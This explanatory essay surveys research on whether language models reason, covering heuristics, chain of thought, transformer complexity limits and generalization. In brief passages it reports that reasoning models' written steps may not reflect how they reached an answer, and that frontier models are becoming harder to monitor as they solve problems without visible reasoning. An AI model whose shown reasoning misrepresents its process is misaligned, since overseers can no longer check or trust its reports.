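# Do language models reason? The question in Anwar et al.'s safety agenda

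## What the agenda asks about reasoning in language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks trained to predict text. They can solve mathematics problems, write software and answer questions about law, but researchers have disagreed for years over whether they do this by reasoning. The disagreement matters for safety as well as for theory, because anyone who relies on these models or fears them needs some idea of what they will do in untested situations.

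In April 2024 Usman Anwar and more than 30 co-authors released *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a research agenda that includes the question of whether language models reason. It sets out 18 challenges and over 200 research questions, and a revised version appeared that September in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The agenda groups the challenges under scientific understanding of the models, methods for developing and deploying them, and sociotechnical problems such as misuse and job losses. Reasoning is one of seven challenges under scientific understanding.

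Anwar and colleagues draw on engineering to argue that we need to understand language models. Engineers can vouch for bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors because they know the underlying physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, and Anwar and colleagues doubt that testing alone can make up for its absence, because the models resemble complex systems in which new behavior emerges.

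Anwar et al. mostly want qualitative understanding. They argue that it may support generalizations that measurement does not, and so remain useful as models are rapidly replaced. They borrow the idea from *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the 1975 Turing Award lecture of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. One of the lecture's examples is the germ theory of disease, which contains no numbers and has many exceptions, but from which physicians learned what kind of cause to look for. A law of this sort for language models might be that they recombine worked examples from their training rather than apply general rules. If that were true, we would know something about next year's model that we could not learn from a score on this year's exam. Such laws can also be wrong. Newell and Simon proposed one for intelligence, that a system for manipulating symbols has the "necessary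 and sufficient means for general intelligent action", and conceded that it might turn out false.

### Tokens, passes and chains of thought

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each input token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions to the list at each position, and a further calculation then transforms each list. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next, and the program picks one. The program adds that token to the text and runs the network again, one pass per token, until the answer is complete. The calculations depend on numbers called parameters, or weights, which are set during training. A model's size is usually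 measured by how many parameters it has.

Because the stack of layers is fixed, each new token passes through the same number of layers, whether it finishes "two plus two is" or answers a hard geometry problem. A chain of thought lets the model do more computation before it answers, because the steps it writes become part of the text and later passes can build on them. In 2021 and 2022 several groups found that models did much better on reasoning problems when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps, sometimes with only the words "let's think step by step". Since late 2024 developers have also trained models to write such steps without prompting. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes these "reasoning models" as ones that "show their working", although the steps they show may not be the ones that produced the answer.

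Researchers try to distinguish reasoning from recall by testing models out of distribution (OOD), on problems that differ from the training data in a specified way. For example, they might train a network to add numbers of up to five digits, then test it on twenty-digit numbers. A network that has learned how to carry should do about as well on the longer numbers, while one that has stored answers to common sums will fail. This test is harder to set up for commercial models because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data.

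### Fundamental or transient?

Anwar et al. define reasoning as "the process of drawing conclusions from prior knowledge". Taken literally, this definition is broad enough to include a model that has seen thousands of similar problems and answers a new one by resemblance. But Anwar et al. also want to know when models rely on heuristics (shortcuts that often give the right answer) and when they "actually perform reasoning", so the intended sense is evidently stricter and depends on how the model reaches its conclusion. Part of the disagreement over whether models reason seems to come from switching between these two senses.

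By early 2024, language models had shown some reasoning behavior in out-of-distribution tests, and larger models scored higher, but even the largest struggled with various kinds of problem. The agenda's central question is whether these limitations are "fundamental in nature, or transient" and likely to disappear with larger models or better training. The answer affects which risks to expect, because Anwar and colleagues see danger both in models that reason badly in unfamiliar situations and in models that reason well but do not try to behave as their developers intend.

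Anwar et al. sketch the two possible answers as curves of reasoning performance against number of parameters. On one curve, larger models solve ever more complex tasks. On the other, some fundamental limitation stops the improvement, however many parameters developers add. The sketch contains no data, and data would not easily settle the question. Even years of rising scores would fit both curves, because the two can look the same until one flattens. Telling them apart before then requires some understanding of what produces the scores.

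The word "fundamental" further complicates the question, because a weakness may be specific to the models of a particular year or may come from the whole approach of training transformers on text. Anwar and colleagues ask for more studies of the approach, since one model's failures don't reliably predict those of its successor.

### Five lines of research

The agenda splits the problem into five subjects, with seven research questions that carry the numbers 41 to 47.

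Question 41 is whether general reasoning reliably improves with scale, and whether a law could predict the improvement. Earlier studies had found that larger models reason better, but Anwar and colleagues call that evidence circumstantial because test problems may have leaked into the training data, and larger models might remember more of them. Researchers had proposed scaling laws for mathematical word problems, but those laws may not hold elsewhere because developers take special care to train models on mathematics. Anwar and colleagues think a conclusive demonstration that scale does not always help would be just as valuable as one that it does.

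Later work suggests that how much scale helps depends on the weakness being tested, so a single curve may not capture it. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted five kinds of fault into chains of thought and had 13 models, spanning three orders of magnitude in size, finish the mathematics problems. Arithmetic errors reduced the small models' accuracy by 50 to 60%, but larger models were much less affected. Unit conversion errors still reduced mid-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%. Superfluous steps had little effect on even the smallest models.

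Question 42 in the agenda is whether mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal calculations, can explain why models succeed at some reasoning problems and fail at others. Anwar and colleagues cite one encouraging result from Hou and colleagues (2023), who found that attention patterns in GPT-2 and LLaMA models contain a structure resembling the tree of steps in a correct solution. But the tasks were simple and artificial, and it was unclear whether the finding would hold for harder or less familiar ones. Anwar and colleagues describe problems that a small model fails and a larger one solves as promising to study, since the comparison could show whether the larger model uses a different method or only applies the same one more accurately.

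**Reasoning other than deduction.** In a deductive inference, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. If all mammals breathe air and whales are mammals, then whales breathe air. Induction, which infers a general rule from particular cases, lacks that guarantee. Someone who has seen the bus come at 8:10 all week expects it at 8:10 on Monday, but it may not come then. Abduction picks the hypothesis that best explains an observation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people who had fallen out go jogging together, and the best explanation is that they are friends again. Causal reasoning is about what would happen if someone intervened. A barometer falls before a storm, but holding its needle up would not prevent the storm.

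Most studies available in 2024 dealt with deduction, and question 43 is how well models handle other kinds of reasoning, including whether they can infer rules from observations. The findings Anwar and colleagues collected are uneven. Models handled some aspects of induction from examples in the prompt. They had trouble forming a valid picture of a situation from a description, though other researchers argued that training gives them a coherent picture of the world at large. Evidence on social reasoning, such as working out what another person believes, was mixed. Causal reasoning was "quite limited", though Lampinen and colleagues (2023) did not consider this an inherent limit of the approach.

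Questions 44 and 45 concern where reasoning ability comes from. Models reason better after training on written-out solutions (reasoning traces), and studies had also credited training on computer code and on following instructions. Nobody had established how much each contributes. Anwar and colleagues suggest using influence functions, which estimate which training examples most affected a given output. It is harder to determine whether training on reasoning traces improves a model's reasoning in general or only gives it better heuristics. This can be tested by checking whether the gain carries over to out-of-distribution problems. Of the seven questions, this one has probably grown most in importance, since the later "reasoning models" are named for this general kind of training.

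**Computational limits.** Theorists had shown that in a single pass, a transformer cannot solve some fairly simple problems, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Intermediate steps make it considerably more powerful. Question 46 is what limits remain when a model can use such steps, and whether any programming language exactly matches the power of transformers. One starting point is RASP, a language designed to describe the computations a transformer can perform.

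Training may never find the weights that would let a transformer carry out an algorithm, even if such weights exist, so question 47 is which algorithms transformers can *learn*. Zhou and colleagues (2023) conjectured, with some experimental support, that a transformer learns the shortest program that fits its training data, among programs written in a version of RASP. If they are right, the length of the program for a general rule helps predict whether a model will learn that rule or a shorter program that fits only the training examples.

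### The dispute in 2026

Two years later, hardly anyone disputes what the models can achieve. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous geometry question that Paul Erdős had left open. People still disagree about how the models reach such results. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* presents the opposing accounts side by side.

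Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, suspects that language models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this hypothesis, a chain of thought adds text to the model's input that makes a correct continuation more likely, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory, and the text need not describe any reasoning. Kambhampati thinks this would explain why models have improved so steadily in coding and mathematics, where programs and proofs can be checked, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. That part of the argument seems weak, because a model that was learning general rules would presumably also learn them fastest where the signal is clearest.

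Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the model behind the unit distance proof was "reasoning like a human would", and invites doubters to read its chain of thought. But Quanta Magazine points out that OpenAI released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model, so outsiders cannot check the claim that way. Bubeck also rejects Apple's well-known 2025 critique, "Illusion of Thinking", as the product of a training quirk in now-obsolete models. He may be right to be wary of negative results in general, since every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that failures in smaller, open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. The same caution applies to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a June 2026 survey that still describes models as "brittle when confronted with novel variants of familiar tasks", because a survey relies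 on results from older models.

Better experiments would help, but out-of-distribution testing, one of the standard tools, has become harder to use. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an interview of August 2026, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on. In mathematics and code, the training data may include nearly everything, which makes it unclear what would count as out of distribution. Mitchell considers the unit distance proof creative because it joined two areas of mathematics in an unexpected way, but she would like to know how many wrong paths the model tried and how it recognized the right one.

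Mitchell proposes borrowing methods from psychologists, who have long studied minds that cannot explain themselves. Psychologists vary the test items and run controls. One AI system answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers very well, but it could still answer them when the experimenters withheld the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave the answers away. Psychologists would call this performance without competence, like that of a student who has memorized a textbook solution and cannot solve a slightly different problem. The reverse also occurs, when a student who could solve the problem freezes in the exam, so a failed test does not prove that the ability is missing.

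Whether this matters in practice depends on how a model is used. Bubeck finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than why. Mitchell grants that AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, is useful although nobody knows which statistical associations it relies on. A biologist can check a predicted structure in the laboratory, but many of the answers people want from AI have no such check. For those, Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, proposes the standard that a system should "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not one calls that reasoning.

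## Heuristics and systematic reasoning

Suppose a language model answers 85 when asked for 37 + 48. It may have used the method children learn, adding 7 and 8 to get 15, writing the 5 and carrying the 1, then adding 3, 4 and 1 to get 8. But it could also have combined two cues without carrying. Numbers ending in 7 and 8 have a sum ending in 5, and a number from 35 to 39 plus one from 45 to 49 always comes to between 80 and 88, so the answer must be 85.

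Carrying is an example of systematic reasoning, which applies a general rule in the same way to every case it covers, including unfamiliar ones. The two cues are heuristics, because a person can use them to reach the right answer without applying the rule that makes it right. Someone with a long enough list of such cues could get every two-digit sum right, so a test of two-digit sums would never show which method they used.

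Researchers can find out which method a model uses by changing the problem while keeping its logic, such as going from two-digit numbers to three-digit ones, or by looking inside the model for the calculation that produced the answer. Changing the problem works even on models whose weights are secret, but a wrong answer can have many causes. Looking inside gets closer to the cause, but it requires access to the weights, and most results so far come from fairly small models on simple tasks.

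### Multiplication as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on compositional tasks, which require combining the results of simpler steps. The tasks were long multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They drew each solution as a graph, with a point for every intermediate result and lines showing which results feed into which. In 7 × 49, for example, 7 × 9 gives 63, which leaves 3 as the last digit and 6 to carry. Then 7 × 4 gives 28, adding the carried 6 makes 34, and putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. Longer numbers produce larger graphs with longer chains of steps, so the graphs give a measure of difficulty.

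Without special training, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew toward five digits. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Neither training it on written-out steps nor $90,000 of extra training fixed this.

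Dziri and colleagues propose that the models match fragments of a problem's graph to fragments they saw in training. For each result in a model's solution, they checked whether the whole calculation leading up to it also occurred in the training data. It did significantly more often when the model's final answer was right. This is only a correlation, and they could not look inside OpenAI's models to confirm the explanation. Stronger evidence comes from multiplications of four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data. In 82.3% of the cases where the final answer was correct, the written steps contained at least one error, so the model can't have got the answer simply by following them.

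*Faith and Fate* has become a standard citation for the view that language models don't really reason. Yet *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* cites it among studies showing that models exhibit "some" reasoning behavior out of distribution. The results support both readings. The models usually got single steps right, and a wrong result more often came from an earlier error than from a new one. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the single steps, but children also memorize their multiplication tables. The models lacked a reliable way to combine the steps.

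### How errors add up

*Faith and Fate* also contains a mathematical argument that these models should fail on long problems. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*^*n*. A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 0.99^100, or about 0.37, probability of completing 100 steps without error. For 1,000 steps, the probability is about 0.00004. The result is very sensitive to *p*. If the model gets 99.9% of steps right, its chance of completing 100 steps without error rises to about 0.90.

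Compounding errors probably don't explain all of GPT-4's trouble with multiplication. The number of steps grows roughly with the product of the two numbers' lengths, so a five-by-five-digit problem takes about 25/9 times as many steps as a three-by-three one. If the errors behind the 59% accuracy on three-by-three problems were independent slips at a constant rate per step, accuracy on the larger problems should have been about 0.59^(25/9), or 23%. Actual accuracy was near zero, which suggests that the model's method itself worked less well on larger numbers.

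The *p*^*n* formula also assumes that a model never recovers from an error. Dziri and colleagues consider a version that allows recovery. Let ε be the chance that a step spoils a correct result, and *c* the chance that a step corrects a wrong one. If *s* is the probability of being right before a step, the probability afterwards is (1 − ε)*s* + *c*(1 − *s*). Over many steps, this probability approaches *c*/(*c* + ε). They take *c* to be much smaller than ε, since a model would recover from an error only by luck, and accuracy on long problems then ends up close to zero.

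That assumption doesn't hold for a model that checks its work. Suppose the model still spoils 1% of correct results at each step, but also has a 50% chance of repairing an existing error. Its accuracy then settles at 0.5/0.51, or about 98%, however long the problem is. So the argument shows only that models that can't find their own mistakes fail on long problems. Checking also has limits, because a model that misremembers the number of feet in a mile will probably misremember it again when it checks. Apple's 2025 tests on long puzzles raise the same question about reasoning models, which do check their work.

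### Changing the problem

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), a group mostly at Apple, applied the changed-problem test to GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each one 50 different ways. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, perhaps because the originals had leaked into their training data. Changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time.

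Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much scores varied between versions with the same logic, but this variation is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored over 12 points higher on its best set of 100 problems than on its worst. Someone who knew the right method but slipped at random on one problem in five would show a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 such sets.

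Their best-known experiment added irrelevant remarks to school math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the accuracy of every model tested, in one case by over 65%. Using every number in a school problem usually works, because these problems rarely mention a number that doesn't matter. But this is a heuristic, since it relies on how people write textbooks rather than on the situation the problem describes.

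*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to olympiad problems, which are hard enough to test much stronger models. The competition draws on 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished. Mathematicians turn each one into a symbolic template, which contains the problem with blanks and a short program that calculates the answer from whatever fills them. One template leaves a triangle's three side lengths blank. Its program solves the problem in seven steps, and a constraint rules out lengths for which the solution would not work. The organizers can therefore produce as many new versions as they like and know the answer to each. They can also reword a problem, rename its variables, move it to a different setting, or add typos and irrelevant information.

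The competition defines robustness for a particular model, problem and kind of change. If the model solves the original problem but gets most of the changed versions wrong, its solution counts as not robust. The organizers leave out unclear cases, such as problems the model solves only some of the time.

Their appendix gives examples of how far accuracy can fall:

| Model | Change to the problem | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
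|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rewording | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typos | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | Renaming | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Expert edits that keep the answer | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Made unanswerable | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | Made unanswerable | 100% | 10% |

Each row describes one model on one problem, so the drops are not averages, and the organizers chose these examples to show that the method can trip up strong models. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per version. If so, a fall from 60% to 30% could easily be chance. The two largest drops come from unanswerable versions, which may, for instance, lack a premise. These versions no longer have the same logic as the original problem, and they test whether the model notices that there is no solution.

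Entrants must predict which solutions are robust, using the model's weights, its internal activity, the probabilities it gives to tokens, or other statistics about its output. The organizers tried two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter model. A classifier that used the model's internal activity at the end of the problem was correct about 58% of the time, with a margin of 7.5 points, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. One that used signs of the model's confidence during its chain of thought did better, at about 69%, with a margin of 10 points. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge website lists a workshop on the competition for December 11, 2026.

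### A bag of heuristics

Arithmetic is simple enough for researchers to trace much of what happens inside a model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, the largest of them Llama3-70B, on two-number problems such as 226 − 68. The models had to answer without a chain of thought. To find which parts of a model mattered, the researchers replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed.

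They found that attention copies information about the numbers and the operation to the last position. There, neurons in the middle and later layers raise the probabilities of particular answers. One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and makes numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when a number is even or falls in a certain range. No single neuron identifies 158, but together they make it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a "bag of heuristics". The heuristics are much like the cues that gave 85 for 37 + 48.

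They then switched off all the neurons belonging to one heuristic at a time. On problems to which the heuristic applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell less on other problems. This is good evidence that the models use these heuristics, because damage to a single general procedure should affect all problems about equally. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots from its training, the heuristics built up gradually and already accounted for most of the model's accuracy in the earliest snapshot that was good at arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of an earlier, more systematic method.

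Tokenization may have made it hard for the models to learn to carry digits. Llama3-8B takes in every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input lacks the separate digits that carrying depends on. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process numbers digit by digit might work differently.

More recent models also use heuristics when they compare quantities. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, and the models answered without writing out any steps. The systematic method is to convert both lengths to the same unit, but accuracy dropped sharply when the two quantities were close. In close comparisons of metric lengths by one small Qwen3 model, two crude cues, which number is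 larger and which unit is larger, explained 76% of the variation in the model's preferences, while the true difference explained only 2%.

### Symbols inside a network

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They hypothesize that the vectors (lists of numbers) inside a network implicitly have the structure of symbols in a formula or a sentence.

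In "cats chase dogs", each word has a role: subject, verb or object. If a network simply added up one vector per word, "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. McCoy and colleagues propose that it combines each word with its role before adding. In their equation, a whole sentence or formula becomes

W(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

where *f*ᵢ is the vector for an item, *r*ᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. W and *b* rearrange the total into a vector of the right size.

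They fitted this equation to the vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, as it worked on six tasks covering arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and sentence rewriting. Then, in every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the problem with those from the equation and let the model answer. Accuracy hardly changed, and the largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. So the equation captures nearly everything about the problem that the model needs to answer.

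McCoy and colleagues also edited parts of the vectors. For the input −2 + 3 × −4, they replaced the component for "3 in this position" with one for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, including ones that moved an adjective from one noun to another, the average success rate was 90.3%. They conclude that the model's symbols are real but approximate, since every edit would work if the symbols were exact.

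The two sets of findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different parts of the process. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's representation of the problem, but the model still had to work out the answer itself, and Nikankin and colleagues had studied that step. A person can understand which numbers to multiply and which to add, and still estimate the result by rules of thumb. McCoy and colleagues state that they describe the structure of the vectors, not how the network produces them. The two groups also studied different models, with no overlap.

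One further result does fit the bag of heuristics. McCoy and colleagues tested their equation on combinations of item and role that they had left out when fitting it. If the network combines items and roles by a general scheme, the equation should also work for these combinations. In five of the six tasks, all except arithmetic, it did much better than a model without such a scheme could. The exception may be only noise, but it is suggestive that the least systematic results came from the subject in which Nikankin and colleagues had found heuristics.

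Symbol-like representations also don't guarantee systematic behavior. In earlier experiments that McCoy and colleagues discuss, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it appeared as the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop orderly representations only for combinations that appear in training. If so, a model could look systematic on familiar problems, in both its representations and its behavior, and still fail on new ones.

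### Finding the rule

In all these tests, the model could have learned the rules of arithmetic, logic or grammar in training. Induction is harder to explain as recall, because the solver first has to work out the rule. When Anwar and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024, models could manage only some aspects of induction.

Linguistics olympiads test this ability in people. A typical puzzle gives a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and contestants must infer enough of the grammar to translate new ones. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues ran an open competition for AI systems on unseen puzzles, and the official jury of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad graded the solutions. One frontier model's score was equivalent to a gold medal.

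Since the puzzles were new, the model could not have remembered their solutions, and fragments of old solutions are less useful when each puzzle has its own rules. The model may have recognized patterns that recur across languages, such as verbs that change with their subject, but human medalists rely on those too.

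## Chain of thought and the limits of transformers

Jason Wei and colleagues were among the groups that showed in 2022 that language models do much better when they write out their steps. Developers now often train models to write these steps by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. The resulting models rely heavily on their chains of thought. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, let open reasoning models write a chain of thought for competition mathematics problems, then erased it before the models answered. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

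This could mean that the model does part of the calculation in the chain, or only that a model trained to answer after a chain does badly without one. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives a reason to expect the first explanation.

### Why written steps add computation

Suppose a user gives a transformer the scrambled links "B to C, D to E, A to B" and asks where two links lead from A. In a single pass, an early layer has to find the link that starts at A and copy B to the last position. A later layer can then find the link that starts at B and retrieve C. The second lookup depends on the result of the first, so the two can't happen in the same layer. A model with forty layers therefore can't follow a hundred links this way in a single pass.

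With a chain of thought, the model writes "B" after the first pass. The next pass starts with B already in the text, so it needs only one lookup to produce C. Each further link requires one more token, and the model can use all its layers for each one.

A single pass could be more efficient than this. While the last position looks up where A leads, the other positions can do their own lookups, so that after one layer the network has computed where two links lead from every point, after two layers four links, and after three layers eight. Six such layers would cover 64 links. A long enough chain would still exceed any fixed number of layers, but shortcuts like this make a limit hard to prove, because a proof has to rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of.

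### Theorems about steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, get around this difficulty by comparing transformers with well-studied classes of problems. Earlier work had shown that a single pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input. Most theorists believe that such circuits can't decide whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no setting of the weights lets a single pass solve this problem for networks of every size.

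Merrill and Sabharwal then let the transformer write *t*(*n*) tokens before answering an input of length *n*, and proved that

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*)

The middle term is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with *t*(*n*) written tokens, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The left term is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps. So a transformer can do in *t*(*n*) tokens whatever the machine can do in *t*(*n*) steps. The right term is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve with about *t*(*n*) + log *n* cells of memory, so a transformer that writes *t*(*n*) tokens can't solve any problem that needs more memory than that.

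How much a chain helps therefore depends on how its length grows with the input:

| Tokens written | Rough number for an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | 10 | Slightly more at best, and probably still not path-finding |
| Proportional to *n* | 1,000 | Any problem that a finite automaton can solve |
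| Proportional to *n*² | 1,000,000 | Path-finding in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Varies | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. An automaton with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, can keep track of five cups while someone swaps them. A transformer can do it by writing down the new order after every swap. It can't do it in a single pass for swap sequences of every length, again assuming an unproved conjecture, that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹.

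The positive results also assume an idealized form of attention and a small change in how the layers rescale their inputs. They show only what is possible in principle. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably require too much compute to be practical.

### Short problems and real models

These theorems allow inputs of any length, but real models have a fixed maximum, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. There are only finitely many networks of twenty points, for example, and a large enough transformer could in principle store the answer for each. The theorems show that a fixed model that answers in one pass will eventually fail if the problems keep growing. They don't establish at what size it will fail, or that any particular model will fail on any particular problem.

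Experiments can locate that point for small models. He and colleagues trained transformers, most with four layers, to work out the combined effect of 8 to 128 shuffles of five objects, which had 60 possible results. Models that wrote the running result after every shuffle solved sequences of every length tested. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy dropped to chance, or one in 60. Models trained without chains did well on short sequences, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain length, which grew with the number of layers.

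In practice, the limit on what a model can do in a single pass rises with its depth. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This is consistent with the theorems, which don't settle how much a deep network can do on problems of moderate length.

He and his colleagues also proved that the content of a chain matters. If the chain is replaced with something unrelated to its content, such as filler tokens or a repetition of the question, the model can do no better than a fixed number of passes could. On shuffles of five objects, it can only guess once the sequences are long enough. Nobody knows how well a single pass could do on competition mathematics, so the large drops there are weaker evidence that the models needed their chains.

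Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain of thought did no harm, while shuffling its tokens was as bad as erasing it. The order of the steps may still have been essential while the model was writing them. Once the chain was finished, it already contained the results, and the model only had to find the answer among them.

### What training finds

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) gives a clear example of a problem that a transformer could solve but doesn't learn to. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in one pass, a model first retrieves John Lennon in its early layers and then Yoko Ono in later ones. If training has stored the fact about Lennon's spouse only in the early layers, the later layers can't retrieve it.

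Kohli and colleagues trained small networks on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combined two facts. They kept 5% of the facts out of the combined questions used in training. An eight-layer transformer never learned to combine those facts, however long it was trained, but a network that ran the same four layers twice did. The eight-layer transformer could have solved the task with the right weights, because running four layers twice is the same calculation as running eight layers in which the last four copy the first four. But nothing in its training pushed it to store a second copy of each fact in the later layers. Writing out the intermediate answer, "John Lennon", should also avoid the problem, because the next pass starts again from the first layer.

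In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured that transformers learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP without loops or branches, in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. The conjecture implies that a model will handle longer inputs than it trained on if a short program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on those data.

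Counting from one number to another has a short RASP-L program. The model looks at the last number it wrote, stops if that was the target, and otherwise adds one. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly up to length 150. According to the summary in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), sorting also generalized to longer inputs, but ordinary addition and parity (deciding whether a symbol occurs an even number of times) did not. Nobody knew a RASP-L program for either. Zhou and colleagues then changed the layout of the problems and their steps so that short programs existed for both, and the models generalized. This is good evidence for the conjecture, which led to a successful intervention as well as explaining known results.

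If the conjecture is right, a chain of thought in the right format may also help by letting the model learn a short program for the next step and reuse it, instead of learning one for the whole calculation.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises a doubt about the conjecture. A large network starts training with random weights that mix many computations together, so a short program may be hard to find even if it exists. Later experiments have still mostly supported the conjecture. Researchers have restated it more formally in a language called C-RASP, and Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, call this framework the most predictive they know of.

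C-RASP can express parity for strings in which the symbol occurs at most 50 times, but transformers trained on this task still fail on longer strings. Zetzsche and colleagues address this apparent counterexample by calculating how many training examples would be enough. Their bound grows exponentially with *k* for parity with a cap of *k* occurrences, but only polynomially for checking that a symbol occurs more than *k* times. Such a bound doesn't prove that fewer examples would fail, but in their experiments the models generalized much better on the second task. The conjecture is still unproved, and it now seems to need the qualification that some expressible programs take far too much data to learn.

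**Learning from right answers.** Zhou and colleagues trained models on correct outputs, whereas developers often reward a reasoning model only for its final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies when such rewards teach a model to take useful steps. In its task, the model is given a starting point and the scrambled links of two separate chains of points. It has to name the last point on the starting point's chain.

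They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer that starts with a slight preference for following links forward learns to go through the chain link by link, provided enough of the training problems start within a few links of the end. It then does so from any starting point, including ones farther from the end than those it trained on. If all the training problems start far from the end, the model stays almost unchanged even after exponentially long training.

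This is because an untrained model wanders. When it starts near the end, making forward steps slightly more likely makes the right answer noticeably more likely, so training reinforces forward steps. When it starts far from the end, it almost always jumps at some point and is then equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward carries almost no information about which steps were useful.

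The same pattern appeared when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on systems of arithmetic equations. They tested it on problems of complexity 15, a measure of how much reasoning the answer requires. Training only on problems of that complexity gave 52.9% accuracy, while training on a mixture from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mixture from 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although it included no problems as hard as those in the test. Training only on very simple problems failed.

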